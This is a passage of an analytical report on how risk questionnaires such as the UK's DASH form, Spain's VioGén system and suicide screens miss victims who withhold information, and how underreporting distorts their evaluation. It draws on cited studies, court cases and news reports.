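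The choice of questions may also explain some of the questionnaire's poor performance. Thornton traces much of their content to a Metropolitan Police analysis of 30 domestic murders in 2001 and 2002, from which the force drew six signs of high risk. Nobody had compared the murders with abuse that did not end in death, so the analysis could not show whether the signs were more common before a murder. Pregnancy or a new baby became one of the six although it featured in only two of the 30 cases. Pregnancy was still among the better predictors in Turner and colleagues' data, so a question chosen on weak evidence can be useful. Many of the other questions had little to do with future harm, and even truthful answers to them would not help police identify victims in danger.

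If a MARAC protects a victim and prevents the predicted assault, her high grade counts as a false alarm. But this can't explain why officers gave a lower grade to 94.3% of the victims who did come to harm. Suppose protection halved the harm among high-risk victims. Counting the victims it saved, officers would have identified about 11% of those in danger instead of 5.7%. Even if every victim with a high grade would otherwise have been seriously harmed, the figure would be about 41%. When Turner and colleagues added charges and other police outcomes to the officers' grades, the AUC rose only from 0.544 to 0.545.

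Unreported violence is harder to rule out as a source of error. If frightened victims also stay silent about later assaults, the officers' true sensitivity could be even lower than 5.7%. But a victim whose first experience of the police was good may be more willing to call again, which makes her case more likely to be counted. Turner and colleagues expect less distortion for serious harm than for minor incidents, because victims report severe offences more often.

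Police have often had no chance to question victims before the most serious violence. Thornton examined all 118 cases of domestic murder, attempted murder, manslaughter and the gravest assaults in the Thames Valley between 2007 and 2009. In 55% of them, the police had no record of earlier contact with the victim. Of the 53 victims they had met, officers had graded six as high-risk and had never assessed another six because the questionnaire did not yet exist. None of the murder victims had received a high grade. Over the same three years, officers gave 2,721 high grades that were not followed by deadly violence. Many of these assessments used the form that DASH replaced, so they do not test DASH alone. They do show that, because deadly violence is rare, trying to predict it produces many more false alarms than honest answers alone could prevent.

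### The case for DASH

The best evidence for the DASH questionnaire comes from the Welsh study by Caulfield and colleagues. From a database of about 25,000 incidents, they took the assessments that preceded deadly violence and those that began a series of repeated abuse. They compared both with assessments after which the police recorded no further abuse. The AUC was 0.67 for deadly violence and 0.62 for persistent abuse, similar to the scores of other domestic violence instruments. High grades were about five times as common before deadly violence as in the comparison group.

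Some of the improvement over Turner and colleagues' results may come from the Welsh study's design. Its comparison group contained only people with no further recorded abuse, which left out victims of less than deadly violence, the hardest group to distinguish from the deadly cases. Turner and colleagues compared seriously harmed victims with everybody else. Deadly violence may also be easier to predict than an assault that causes an injury.

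A fivefold difference is also possible when officers miss most of the victims. If they had graded 10% of the deadly cases and 2% of the harmless ones as high-risk, the ratio would be five, but they would have missed nine in ten deadly cases. Caulfield and colleagues' results can therefore be consistent with Thornton's.

Caulfield and colleagues also found that many of the questions predicted nothing. A shorter form without them reached an AUC of 0.80 for deadly violence. Choosing questions by how well they worked on past cases tends to make a form look more accurate than it is, so testing the shorter form on other forces' records would be fairer. Turner and colleagues found that they could drop more than half of the questions with almost no loss of accuracy, although the short version still predicted poorly in their data.

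SafeLives, the charity that helped to develop DASH, wants to update it. Its *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025) warns against scrapping a widely used form before a safe and tested alternative exists. It describes DASH as a guide to a conversation that depends on trained staff with enough time. The charity's chief executive, Ellen Miller, told Reuters that "the problem is police officers' values and behaviours" (*Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool*, 2025).

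The evidence partly supports this. If better officers get better answers, the same form could work better when they use it. But the police had been using DASH for years in the rushed conditions that make disclosure difficult, and a form for front-line officers has to work in those conditions. SafeLives also argues that victims are the best judges of their own risk. The earlier studies of women's predictions showed that their judgement is valuable but misses about half of those who come to harm, and a victim can share it only if she feels able to speak. Ngozi Fulani, who runs a charity for African and Caribbean victims, told Reuters that DASH may fail many of them because they do not trust the police. Retraining officers to count the answers properly would not address that distrust.

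### "Not known" and the death of Bethany Fields

Bethany Fields reported her ex-boyfriend's abuse at a police station in northern England a month before he stabbed her to death. He had threatened to kill her, but the police did not grade her as high-risk. According to Reuters, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog for England and Wales, found that the officer was too inexperienced to do the assessment and lacked supervision.

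The watchdog also criticized the form's third answer option, arguing that it makes officers less likely to confirm a possible "yes", so the victim collects fewer ticks and may not reach the threshold for extra help. This is plausible, and the 16,000 blank forms suggest that officers do use the option to avoid finding out. But if they had to choose between "yes" and "no", some would write "no" for a victim who was merely hesitant, and the next person to read the form would not know there had been any doubt. Keeping the option and requiring an officer to follow up each blank would address the watchdog's concern without creating false denials.

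Fields had gone to the police to report the danger, so fear of disclosure does not explain her grade well. The same is true of Fawziyah Javed, whose husband pushed her to her death in Edinburgh in 2021, when she was 17 weeks pregnant. Her mother told Reuters that Javed had reported his violence and control, but that officers called her medium-risk and never referred her for high-risk support. Gentler questioning would not have helped much if the assessor already had the crucial facts and gave them too little weight.

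### What the government has decided

In August 2025, Jess Phillips, then the safeguarding minister, told the BBC that DASH "doesn't work", according to The Week's *Dash*. Today's Family Lawyer's *Dash assessment failures* gives a fuller, more cautious version of her remarks. She called this view an instinct, said that the government could not simply replace the form, and added that a better tool would not improve outcomes on its own. She thought services were using DASH to ration help after years of cuts.

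*Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025), a statement from the National Police Chiefs' Council, says that a 2015 College of Policing review found officers using the DASH questionnaire inconsistently and paying too little attention to controlling behaviour. The College then developed another form, DARA, which it now recommends for the first officer at the scene. Specialists who reassess a case later can still use DASH, and most other agencies still use it.

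The government had by then asked SafeLives, the charity behind DASH, to gather views on how agencies assess risk. The New Statesman (2025) objected that SafeLives was being asked to examine a system built around its own tool. SafeLives replied that it was running a short series of workshops and listening sessions and had no power to review or rewrite DASH. These limits answer the worry about control, but they also mean the exercise could not settle whether DASH works. Refuge (2025), another large domestic abuse charity, called for a government-led review and said it would accept a new tool if the evidence showed it was better.

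In November 2025, the Home Office told Parliament in a written answer, *Gender Based Violence* (2025), that a new national policing centre for violence against women and girls would review police risk tools. Findings from SafeLives would feed into separate, non-binding guidance for agencies working together. The following month, the Home Office published an action plan, *Freedom from violence and abuse volume 2* (2025), which promised that guidance by spring 2026 and better training for front-line officers by 2029. The plan's commitments on risk assessment did not include withdrawing DASH.

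Some forces are setting their own dates for changing forms. Hampshire County Council's *Risk management, MARAC and Daily MARAC* says that the local police would adopt DARA from April 2026, while other agencies would continue to complete DASH where they could. Ministers have put more emphasis on specialist staff than on the form. Under a policy known as Raneem's Law, domestic abuse specialists work in police control rooms, where they check risk assessments and advise officers on their way to an incident. According to Westminster Brief, the government has since told the Commons that the number of forces with these specialists has trebled.

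In June 2026, Baroness Neate told the new minister, Natalie Fleet, that police officers often arrive without knowing about earlier incidents (House of Lords Domestic Abuse Act 2021 Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Baroness Barran added that a call handler could simply tell them there had been five call-outs in six months. Gisela Carr, a Home Office official, accepted that this was a problem and described work to link family court orders with police systems. An officer who knew the history could use it to grade the case, even if the victim said nothing at the door.

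## What happens in Spain's VioGén system when victims say little?

Spanish police have to assess a victim's risk even when she tells them very little. The Interior Ministry's current VioGén protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), requires officers to fill in the form themselves and never hand it to her. They should check her account against documents and the accounts of witnesses, relatives and the suspected abuser, and they must assess the risk even if she refuses to make a complaint. In practice, much of the information still comes from one interview with her, sometimes only hours after an assault.

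### From an interview to a level of protection

The form for a first assessment lists 35 indicators, such as the use of a weapon, the man's jealousy or suicide threats, and the woman's intention to leave him. The officer marks those present, and the software adds up their fixed weights. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organization that examines how algorithms affect people, describes how developers built an earlier version of the formula. They followed the cases of 3,907 women from their reports of violence in the autumn of 2015 to the end of the following April. They used 60% of the cases to build the formula and 40% to test it, and gave extra weight to indicators that experts linked to homicide.

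The developers then chose cut-offs that would put few false negatives in the lowest level, but they also matched the number of women at each level to the protection the police could provide. A woman's level therefore depends on police resources as well as on her answers.

The scores in the table come from that earlier version. The deadlines applied until 2025, according to Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, researchers at two universities in Valencia. The protection listed for every level except negligible comes from the current protocol, which has dropped that level.

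| Level | Score | Next assessment within | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | up to 9.4 | 90 days | Mainly follow-up calls |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 60 days | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 30 days | Occasional patrols at her home, her work and her children's school |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 7 days | Frequent checks on the man's movements, a request for an electronic tag |
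| Extreme | over 45.3 | 72 hours | Round-the-clock police protection |

An indicator that the officer does not mark as present adds nothing to the total, whether the woman denied it, refused to discuss it or was never asked about it. In the earlier version, a mental disorder in the man added 3 points. A woman whose true total was 24 should have been rated medium risk. If neither she nor anyone else mentioned his disorder, she scored 21 and was rated low risk, which meant no patrols and a wait of up to 60 days for the next assessment instead of 30.

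Officers can raise the computed level but cannot lower it. They keep it in about 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025), though current practice may differ. The computed level may usually be reasonable, so frequent agreement is not in itself a fault. But if a frightened woman has said little, the officer in the room may be the only person who can notice that something is missing.

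Since 2019 the software has run a second calculation, the H-scale, for the risk of very serious or lethal violence. Of its 13 indicators, the strongest predictors are the man's suicide threats, recent money or work problems, and the woman's own addiction or substance abuse. If the combination looks dangerous enough, the software marks the case as one of "special relevance", and the police report recommends that the court order a further expert evaluation. The developers report a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 60% and an AUC of 0.80, which is better than the full DASH form's result even in the Welsh study.

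### Killed after a low rating

*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024) examined Spanish judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. Of these women, 55 (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk.

The Interior Ministry replied that the risk scores of murdered women do not give an accurate picture of the system. Some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner from the one police had assessed. Both objections are reasonable, but the ministry declined to release the ratings of all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007, which would have allowed a better count. It added that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, since only about 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system had been killed.

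For comparison with the 56%, 83% of all active cases had one of the two lowest ratings at the time of the investigation. A system that assigned the same mix of levels at random would have given those ratings to about 83% of the murdered women. VioGén did better, but not by much, since a negligible or low rating divides the odds of being killed by only about 1.5. A tally by Martínez Garay and colleagues is less favourable. It gives levels for 81 women murdered from 2007 to 2016, of whom 64 (79%) had one of the two lowest ratings, compared with more than 90% of active cases by the end of that period.

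A high rating is more informative than a low one. From 2013 to 2015, 0.32% of high-risk cases ended in a killing, compared with 0.01% of negligible-risk cases, although the first figure is based on only a handful of deaths. The earlier worked examples showed the same imbalance. Either weak questions or withheld answers can cause it.

Luz, a woman from a village in southern Spain, told The New York Times that police repeatedly rated her as low-risk after her partner's attacks. She knew some of the officers personally and had been too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. Women keep things silent, she said, "not because we want to lie but out of fear". After she began working with a lawyer who specialized in gender violence, her rating rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

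On the earlier version's scale, moving from low to extreme takes at least 23 points, about a third of the highest total the developers observed. If her score rose only because she said more, she must have held back a large part of her history. The lawyer may also have made officers listen more carefully or persuaded them to raise the level themselves. Either way, she had little protection while the tool lacked the facts it needed to rate her correctly.

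In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband regularly punched and kicked her, and that he had just beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. She received a low risk rating. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. Her answers may have been incomplete because she was exhausted, rather than because she was minimizing or concealing the abuse. Neighbours who had heard her screams and staff at her children's school who had seen signs of trouble could have corroborated her account, but police interviewed none of them.

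Hemid obtained a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored, according to family and friends. Her brother-in-law said he asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police would do nothing because of her low score. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the assessment.

### What women said about the interview

Eticas tried to find out how often interviews go wrong. It had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit and asked for the data behind the system, but never received access. So it used public records and interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén in four regions between 2019 and 2021. The Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of more than 27,000 survivors of domestic violence, helped recruit them.

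More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. One heard the officers say "VioGén" but didn't know what it meant, and another thought the score determined the distance for a restraining order. Another woman had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Several found it hard to recall past events in order so soon after an assault. A lawyer said that how well a woman understood the questions depended heavily on her education. Most of these problems involve misunderstanding or shock, so reassuring the women that it was safe to talk would not have solved them.

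Eticas concludes that such problems produce poor or biased data in 80% of cases, which is more than its evidence supports. The problems included a lack of legal or psychological support, which can make an interview miserable without making any answer wrong. Nobody compared the women's answers with other evidence. Eticas also acknowledges that its sample does not represent victims in general, and women who have joined a survivors' network may have had unusual experiences of the police. The interviews show ways that answers go wrong, but they cannot be used to measure how often this happens.

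Juan José López-Ossorio, who leads research on gender violence at the ministry and helped to create VioGén, dismissed the audit. "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" he asked the BBC. The ministry could have granted that access, but López-Ossorio fears that an outside audit could endanger women in the system and compromise its procedures.

His objection applies better to another part of the audit. Eticas looked at 126 murdered women who had previously complained to the police and counted the 71 (56%) who had no protection order as false negatives. But judges decide on those orders, and they can refuse one to a woman rated medium risk or grant one to a woman rated low risk. The percentage happens to match the one from the newspaper's investigation, but it does not measure the accuracy of VioGén's levels.

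### Who set the lowest level for Stefany González Escarraman?

In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, who was 26, told police near Seville that her husband had punched her in the face and choked her. They interviewed her for about five hours and sent her case to court with the lowest risk rating. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband stabbed her to death. In September 2020 Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her.

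Accounts differ on whether the software or the police chose the rating. According to The New York Times, VioGén produced it. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, attributes the state's liability to a calculation error, which also suggests the software was responsible. But Del Pozo Pérez (2023), in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*, writes that the software returned "low" and that officers reduced it to the lowest level without further enquiries. Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, blames defective control of the assessment, which could fit either account.

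The most direct evidence is a passage from the judgment, provided by Del Pozo Pérez, in which the judge who refused the order describes the risk as rated "by the officers". But the judge could have used the same words for a level that the software had computed and the officers had accepted. The claim that the officers lowered the level also conflicts with the rule that they can only raise it, unless that rule did not yet apply in 2016. It is therefore uncertain who entered the final level.

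According to Del Pozo Pérez, the court found that officers had left out facts that would have produced a much more serious rating. The husband did have a record for gender violence. González Escarraman had injuries and he had none, their children had been present, and she had alleged sexual violence. If the software did return the lowest level, it was because the officers had given it incomplete information. She had spoken to them for hours, so a better way of encouraging disclosure would not have prevented this false negative.

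### When the outcome also depends on victims

VioGén's main score estimates the risk of any new act of gender violence, from a breached court order to an attempted murder. To choose the score's weights and check its results, the ministry needs to know which women suffered such an act, and it usually learns this from the women's own reports.

Much of the evidence that the system works also depends on what victims report. The ministry says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. It also says that 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk have reported further harm. As with DASH, unreported violence would make both sets of figures look too good.

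Underreporting can also distort the weights in a risk formula, though this is harder to see. Imagine 1,000 women with family nearby and 1,000 without. Partners attack 200 women in the first group again and 400 in the second, so isolation doubles the risk. Suppose that 80% of the women with family nearby report the new attack, but only 40% of the isolated women do. The police then record 160 repeat attacks in each group. A developer who fits a formula to those records will give isolation a weight of zero. Tests that use the same kind of records won't reveal the error, because isolated women report no more new attacks than the others.

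If reporting in the second group fell below 40%, isolation would even appear to protect women. Something similar might explain the odd DASH result that victims who mentioned threats to their children seemed less likely to come to harm.

A low rating can then make the missing reports harder to notice, because police contact the woman less often and have fewer chances to hear about a new attack. They can also close a low- or medium-risk case without court measures if she repeatedly refuses protection. The software does not learn by itself, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, so gaps in the records affect later scores only when developers revise the formula.

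Martínez Garay and colleagues suspect that this is happening to women born outside Spain. According to surveys, these women suffer more partner violence than Spanish-born women, and the violence is more serious. They also report it more often. As one would expect, they are over-represented in VioGén, but most strongly among closed cases and at the lowest levels of risk. The ministry explains this by saying that foreign-born women report fewer new assaults after a first complaint, which it takes to mean that they suffer fewer.

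The researchers could not check this against the ministry's data, so they looked at killings, which police normally discover even if the victim never called again. Between 2015 and 2021, partners or former partners killed 43 Spanish-born and 41 foreign-born women who had made an earlier complaint. Spain has far fewer foreign-born women, so the rates were 12.88 deaths per million foreign-born women and 2.48 per million Spanish-born women. The counts show that these rates are totals for the seven years, although the researchers label them as yearly averages.

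Foreign-born women were killed at 5.2 times the rate of Spanish-born women, which casts doubt on the ministry's explanation but does not refute it. The researchers divided the deaths by all women in each population, not by the number who had complained. If foreign-born women also made complaints at 5.2 times the Spanish-born rate, both groups would have the same chance of being killed after a complaint. Foreign-born women would be safer after complaining only if their complaint rate were more than 5.2 times as high, which is possible but would be a very large difference. A group could also suffer more killings but fewer lesser assaults.

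Even if foreign-born women do report too few new assaults, the cause may be police turning them away rather than the women staying silent. One migrant woman told Eticas that police refused her first complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where officers treated her well and she received a high risk rating. If she had given up after the first attempt, the records would have shown no violence against her.

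### Hundreds of alarms for each killing

Martínez Garay and colleagues suggest using the homicide scale to solve this problem, since police can record murders without relying on the victim's account. This makes the outcome data more reliable, but the answers used to score the scale can still be false. The woman's own addiction is among the strongest predictors, and a mother who fears losing her children has a reason to hide it.

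A separate problem is that killings by partners are rare. Partners or former partners kill about 53 women a year in Spain, and only about 16 of these women have made an earlier complaint. With a sensitivity of about 80%, the homicide scale would flag at most 13 of the 16. But in 2024 around 11,000 cases were flagged at any one time. The Valencia researchers calculate that if courts jailed every man in those cases, they would jail 846 men for each killing they prevented. The researchers consider this grossly disproportionate, but they don't object to giving all the flagged women more police protection if there is enough money.

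Better answers would do little to change this. Even if women disclosed enough for the scale to identify all 16 victims, it would still flag almost 700 cases for each killing, and fuller disclosure would probably add more flags. The researchers calculate that the ratio would fall to 262 flagged cases per killing if every murdered woman had complained beforehand. That figure is too optimistic because it assumes the extra complaints would produce no extra flags.

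The developers' own figures look much better, with 19% of flagged cases in their study ending in a killing. Given the scale's sensitivity and specificity, this implies that about one in ten cases in the study was a homicide, hundreds of times the proportion in everyday police work.

The study's sensitivity may not carry over to police work either. A specificity of 60% means flagging about 40% of the women whose partners will not kill them, yet the 11,000 flagged cases were only about 12% of the active total. Officers may have removed many flags at later assessments. If police instead use a stricter threshold than the study's, the scale will miss more than a fifth of the victims.

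### The 2025 protocol

The new protocol and an updated system, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025. Women who would previously have been rated negligible risk are now rated low risk, because the ministry accepted that the old label was misleading when some women who had received it later suffered serious attacks. Police can no longer report to a judge that they saw no risk. But the change gives these women little extra attention, because a low-risk case without court measures still waits up to 90 days between routine assessments, as negligible cases did before.

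Other changes address women who say little. Under the protocol, officers should interview the victim in private, without a time limit if possible, and let her bring someone she trusts. They should ask open questions and mark as few indicators as possible "not known". They have up to 72 hours to improve the first assessment as more information comes in. They should also notice when a woman excuses the man, blames herself or sees much less danger than the assessment indicates. This advice is sensible, but it depends on the overworked officers whose hurried interviews were part of the problem.

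The protocol also cuts the deadline for a second assessment of medium-risk cases from 30 days to 15. The BBC describes the case of Lina, a woman from Benalmádena who told police in January 2025 that her former partner had threatened her. She received a medium-risk rating while the 30-day deadline still applied, and she died in a fire at her home three weeks later. Police arrested her former partner. She had reported the danger, so an earlier follow-up might have helped her more than a better questionnaire.

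Women without legal residence still have a reason to keep quiet. Officers must tell them that victims of gender violence can obtain a residence and work permit, and any immigration proceedings stop until the criminal case ends. But officers must also report the women's irregular status to the immigration authorities. According to Eticas, deportation proceedings can go ahead if the court does not confirm the violence. A woman who doubts that a judge will believe her may therefore decide it is too dangerous to call the police.

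It is too early to judge the protocol by the number of killings. About 16 women who have complained are killed each year, and chance can easily move that total up or down by four, so only a very large improvement could be detected in the first year and a half. Reports of repeat violence are far more numerous but harder to interpret, because if the new interviews persuade more women to speak and to call again after another attack, recorded repeat violence could rise even as the women become safer.

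## What do suicide and mental-health screens miss?

Suicide researchers have an advantage over domestic abuse researchers because officials record a death whether or not the person ever asked for help. They can start with the people who died and look up whether those people had mentioned suicidal thoughts. But such thoughts come and go, so a patient who said "no" when asked in March and died in October may have been hiding them or may not have had them yet.

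### Most of the people who died had not mentioned suicidal thoughts

McHugh and colleagues pooled 71 studies of almost 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. They treated the expression of suicidal thoughts as a test for later suicide and calculated its sensitivity and specificity. The table's last column can be roughly calculated from the other two.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | A "no" divides the odds of suicide by about |
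|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric care | 46% | 81% | 1.5 |
| Elsewhere, such as primary care, armies and prisons | 22% | 96% | 1.2 |
| All studies | 41% | 86% | 1.5 |

Among people outside psychiatric care who died by suicide, nearly 80% had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the time recorded in the studies. Sensitivity varied widely around the averages, from 0% to 97% across the 71 studies.

The 80% figure does not measure how many people concealed suicidal thoughts. The prospective studies followed people for nine years on average, and a person can become suicidal in far less time. McHugh and colleagues think it likely that many of the people who had expressed no suicidal thoughts developed them closer to their deaths. In most of the studies, it was also unclear how suicidal thoughts were assessed, so some people counted as not expressing any may never have been asked.

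Some people also leave suicidal thoughts unreported because of how the question is worded. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 of 1,570 participants said they had never seriously thought about killing themselves. When the researchers offered them a list of specific thoughts, 46 of the 332 (14%) picked "I should kill myself" or "maybe I should kill myself". Some of them may have decided that a "maybe" was not serious and answered the first question honestly, like the new mother who did not recognize her state of mind in the word "suicidal".

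Outright denial to a doctor may account for only a small share of missed cases. Mérelle, Foppen and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, cite a retrospective study of adults who died by suicide, 8% of whom had denied suicidal thoughts when their doctor asked. But doctors had not necessarily asked the others, and more might have denied such thoughts if asked.

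### Denying a past suicide attempt

Suicidal thoughts can come and go between visits, but a past suicide attempt stays in a patient's history, so a patient who reports one at the first visit and denies it at the second has given at least one wrong answer. Ros, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure*, looked for such reversals at a children's hospital in Chicago, where staff gave the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) to every patient aged 10 or over. Three of the four questions cover recent suicidal thoughts, and the fourth asks whether the patient has ever attempted suicide. A "yes" to any of them makes the screen positive.

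Staff screened patients more than 23,000 times in about four years. Most of those patients had no suicide attempt to deny, but roughly 500 of the screenings were of patients who had already reported one. At 140 of these (28%), the patient now said there had been no attempt.

The researchers read the medical charts and found that the first answer was wrong in 26 cases. Some patients had misunderstood the question, for instance by counting a plan they had not carried out, and some errors were administrative. In another 40 cases, staff assessed the patient despite the denial, often because they knew of earlier psychiatric problems. In the remaining 74 cases, involving 67 patients, nobody assessed the risk further.

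Some of those 74 denials may have been truthful, because in 35 of them nobody had checked the first "yes" either. Among the 101 reversals where staff had checked it, 26 patients turned out not to have attempted suicide. If the same proportion applies to the 35, about nine of the 74 denials were truthful.

The charts cannot show why the others changed their answers. At 69 of the 74 visits, the patient had come about a medical problem and may have wanted treatment for it without a psychiatric interview. Patients whose first disclosure had led to nothing may have seen no point in repeating it. The hospital had the earlier "yes" on file, but under its rules an old "yes" did not prompt a new assessment. A reminder on the screen could have brought these patients to a clinician's attention even if they kept denying the attempt.

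*Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk* (DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues, 2019) shows a similar contradiction in the children's emergency department at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Of 1,162 young people who came there because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, 150 (12.9%) screened negative on the ASQ at the same visit. The paper's figure of 14.8% comes from dividing the 150 by the number who screened positive.

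DeVylder and colleagues suggest that the suicidal thoughts had passed by the time the nurse asked, or that the child chose not to talk about them. The first explanation is weak because the questions also cover the past few weeks. It seems more likely that many of these children hid their thoughts, particularly as parents were in the room for some of the screenings. A few parents may instead have brought in a child who had never been suicidal.

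### What soldiers report when they give their names

Researchers can also separate concealed symptoms from absent ones by asking about them at the same time under two sets of conditions. In 2008, a team led by the army psychiatrist Christopher Warner did this with an American infantry brigade that was about to leave Iraq. All returning troops fill in a health form that goes on their medical record. Warner's team also invited 2,500 of the soldiers to answer the same mental-health questions anonymously, and 1,712 did. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* gives the results.

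| What soldiers reported | Named form | Anonymous form | Named rate as a share of anonymous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about conflict with family | 5.4% | 8.6% | 63% |
| Symptoms of depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 4.2% | 12.1% | 35% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% | 26% |

The gap was widest for suicidal thoughts and narrowest for family conflict, which carries less stigma. We would expect this pattern if soldiers were hiding the answers they thought most damaging. The soldiers completed the two forms at about the same time, so the gap can't be explained just by suicidal thoughts that arose later.

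The anonymous survey was voluntary, so troubled soldiers may have been more likely to take part. But the routine form missed many cases even if every soldier who skipped the survey was well. About 147 of the roughly 3,500 soldiers in the brigade who completed the routine form (4.2%) reported symptoms of depression or PTSD, compared with about 207 on the anonymous survey. The routine form therefore missed at least 60 of the 207, or 29%. For suicidal thoughts, the same calculation gives about 42 soldiers on the routine form and 80 on the anonymous survey, so the routine form missed nearly half. The true shares are probably higher, because some of the soldiers who skipped the survey must have had symptoms too.

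In Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops*, Warner said that soldiers worried about their careers and how others would see them. Many also believed that a positive result would delay their return home. Elspeth Cameron Ritchie, a former army psychiatrist, told Psychiatric News that this had never been official policy, but a soldier who believed it had as much reason to tick "no" as if it were true.

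Only about a fifth of the soldiers with symptoms of depression or PTSD told Warner's team that they were uncomfortable answering the routine form honestly. The difference between results on the forms suggests a much larger share. Some soldiers may not have wanted to admit their discomfort, and others may have rushed through the routine form as they left Iraq without thinking they were hiding anything.

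A study of British troops in Iraq helps with the problem of volunteers, because 611 of the 612 people approached took part. In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) handed out named and anonymous questionnaires alternately. Of the troops who gave their names, 1.7% had probable PTSD, compared with 4.8% of those who did not. The named rate was therefore about 35% of the anonymous rate, the same proportion as in the American study. The match is partly luck, because the British figures are based on only 20 cases.

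British troops with named forms also had less to fear than the Americans, because the researchers promised all the British troops that commanders would not see their answers and that nobody would be referred for treatment. If the difference is real, putting names on the forms lowered reporting even though the consequences were supposed to be the same. Shame may explain this better than career worries. Troops with anonymous forms were more likely to say that seeking help would be embarrassing or make them look weak, but about 41% of both groups said it would harm their careers.

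Fear and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for common mental disorders, such as anxiety and depression, and call the contrast with PTSD puzzling. The contrast may not need an explanation, because the anonymous group did report these disorders more often (22.9% against 18.1%) and the study was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

They also consider the PTSD gap probably acceptable in the British forces, where the disorder is uncommon. That is reasonable for a survey estimating how many troops are ill, since an error of three percentage points matters little. But missing two out of three would be a serious failure for a screen meant to find those troops, however common or rare the disorder is.

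### Checking soldiers' answers against their medical records

Checking answers against medical records can reveal a false "no" without an anonymous survey. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* (Nevin, 2009) examined the form American troops complete before deployment, which asks whether they have sought counselling or care for their mental health in the past year. Of 11,179 troops sent to Afghanistan, 465 had a psychiatric diagnosis on record from that year, but only 224 of those 465 (48%) answered "yes".

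Some of the other 241 may have answered in good faith. The diagnoses included attention-deficit disorders and temporary reactions to stress, and a soldier who saw a family doctor about poor sleep might not think of the visit as mental-health care. By contrast, of the seven soldiers with a completed form who had been hospitalized mainly for psychiatric reasons, six said "yes". The sample also includes only troops who were deployed. If an honest answer kept some soldiers at home, the sample omits them, and the form may have caught more than 48% of diagnosed troops overall.

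Disclosing psychiatric treatment did not always prevent deployment. In the wider group from which Nevin drew these forms, 210 people went to Afghanistan even though a health worker had marked their latest form "not deployable". Of these, 21 had a recent psychiatric diagnosis, and 14 of those 21 had disclosed their treatment.

### When an honest answer brings a phone call

The clearest admissions of concealment come from people who had already agreed to discuss their suicidal thoughts with researchers. For *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Knorr and Ammerman (2025) recruited American adults who had been suicidal in the previous six months and sent questions to their phones three times a day for 30 days. Participants rated statements such as "I want to die" from 1 to 5. If they rated either of the two most serious statements 3 or higher, a team member phoned within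 12 hours to assess the danger, so a participant could avoid the call by rating both below 3.

81 participants later recalled having suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey. Of these, 48 (59%) said they had understated or hidden the thoughts at least once, and 26 had done so repeatedly. Most of those who had considered doing so said they did not want the team to contact them. About half feared a visit from the emergency services, and about a third feared involuntary hospitalization.

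The team had tried to prevent these fears. Before the study began, it told participants that survey answers alone would not bring emergency services to their homes. It later assessed 33 people by phone or text, 78 times in all, and never called the police or sent anyone to hospital. But participants could not know this in advance, and some had had worse experiences elsewhere. One said that even the app's automatic reminder of a crisis line discouraged honest answers, because of bad experiences with the service.

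Concealment varied with how much contact participants had had with the team. Among those who completed at least two of the risk assessments, 65% had rated their thoughts too low. Among the 15 who replied to the team but did not go through with an assessment, 53% had hidden their thoughts altogether. The study cannot show whether the calls taught people to conceal, because people with more intense thoughts received more calls and also had more to hide.

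The admissions depend on memory and candour. On the phone surveys, 92 of the 94 people who completed the follow-up had reported some suicidal thoughts, but 11 later said they did not remember having any. Others may have been unwilling to admit they had misled the researchers. The 59% also comes from volunteers in a study with a low threshold for calling, and Knorr and Ammerman mention earlier research in which only 22% under-reported their suicidal intent. Hospital patients might hide more because a doctor can detain them, or less because many came for help.

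Concealment makes it hard to tell whether the calls helped. After participants reported worse thoughts than usual, their next score was on average 0.27 points lower, on a scale from 4 to 20, if the team had called to assess them in between. The conversation may have helped slightly, but people answering a little less honestly to avoid another call would produce the same drop.

### What asking still finds

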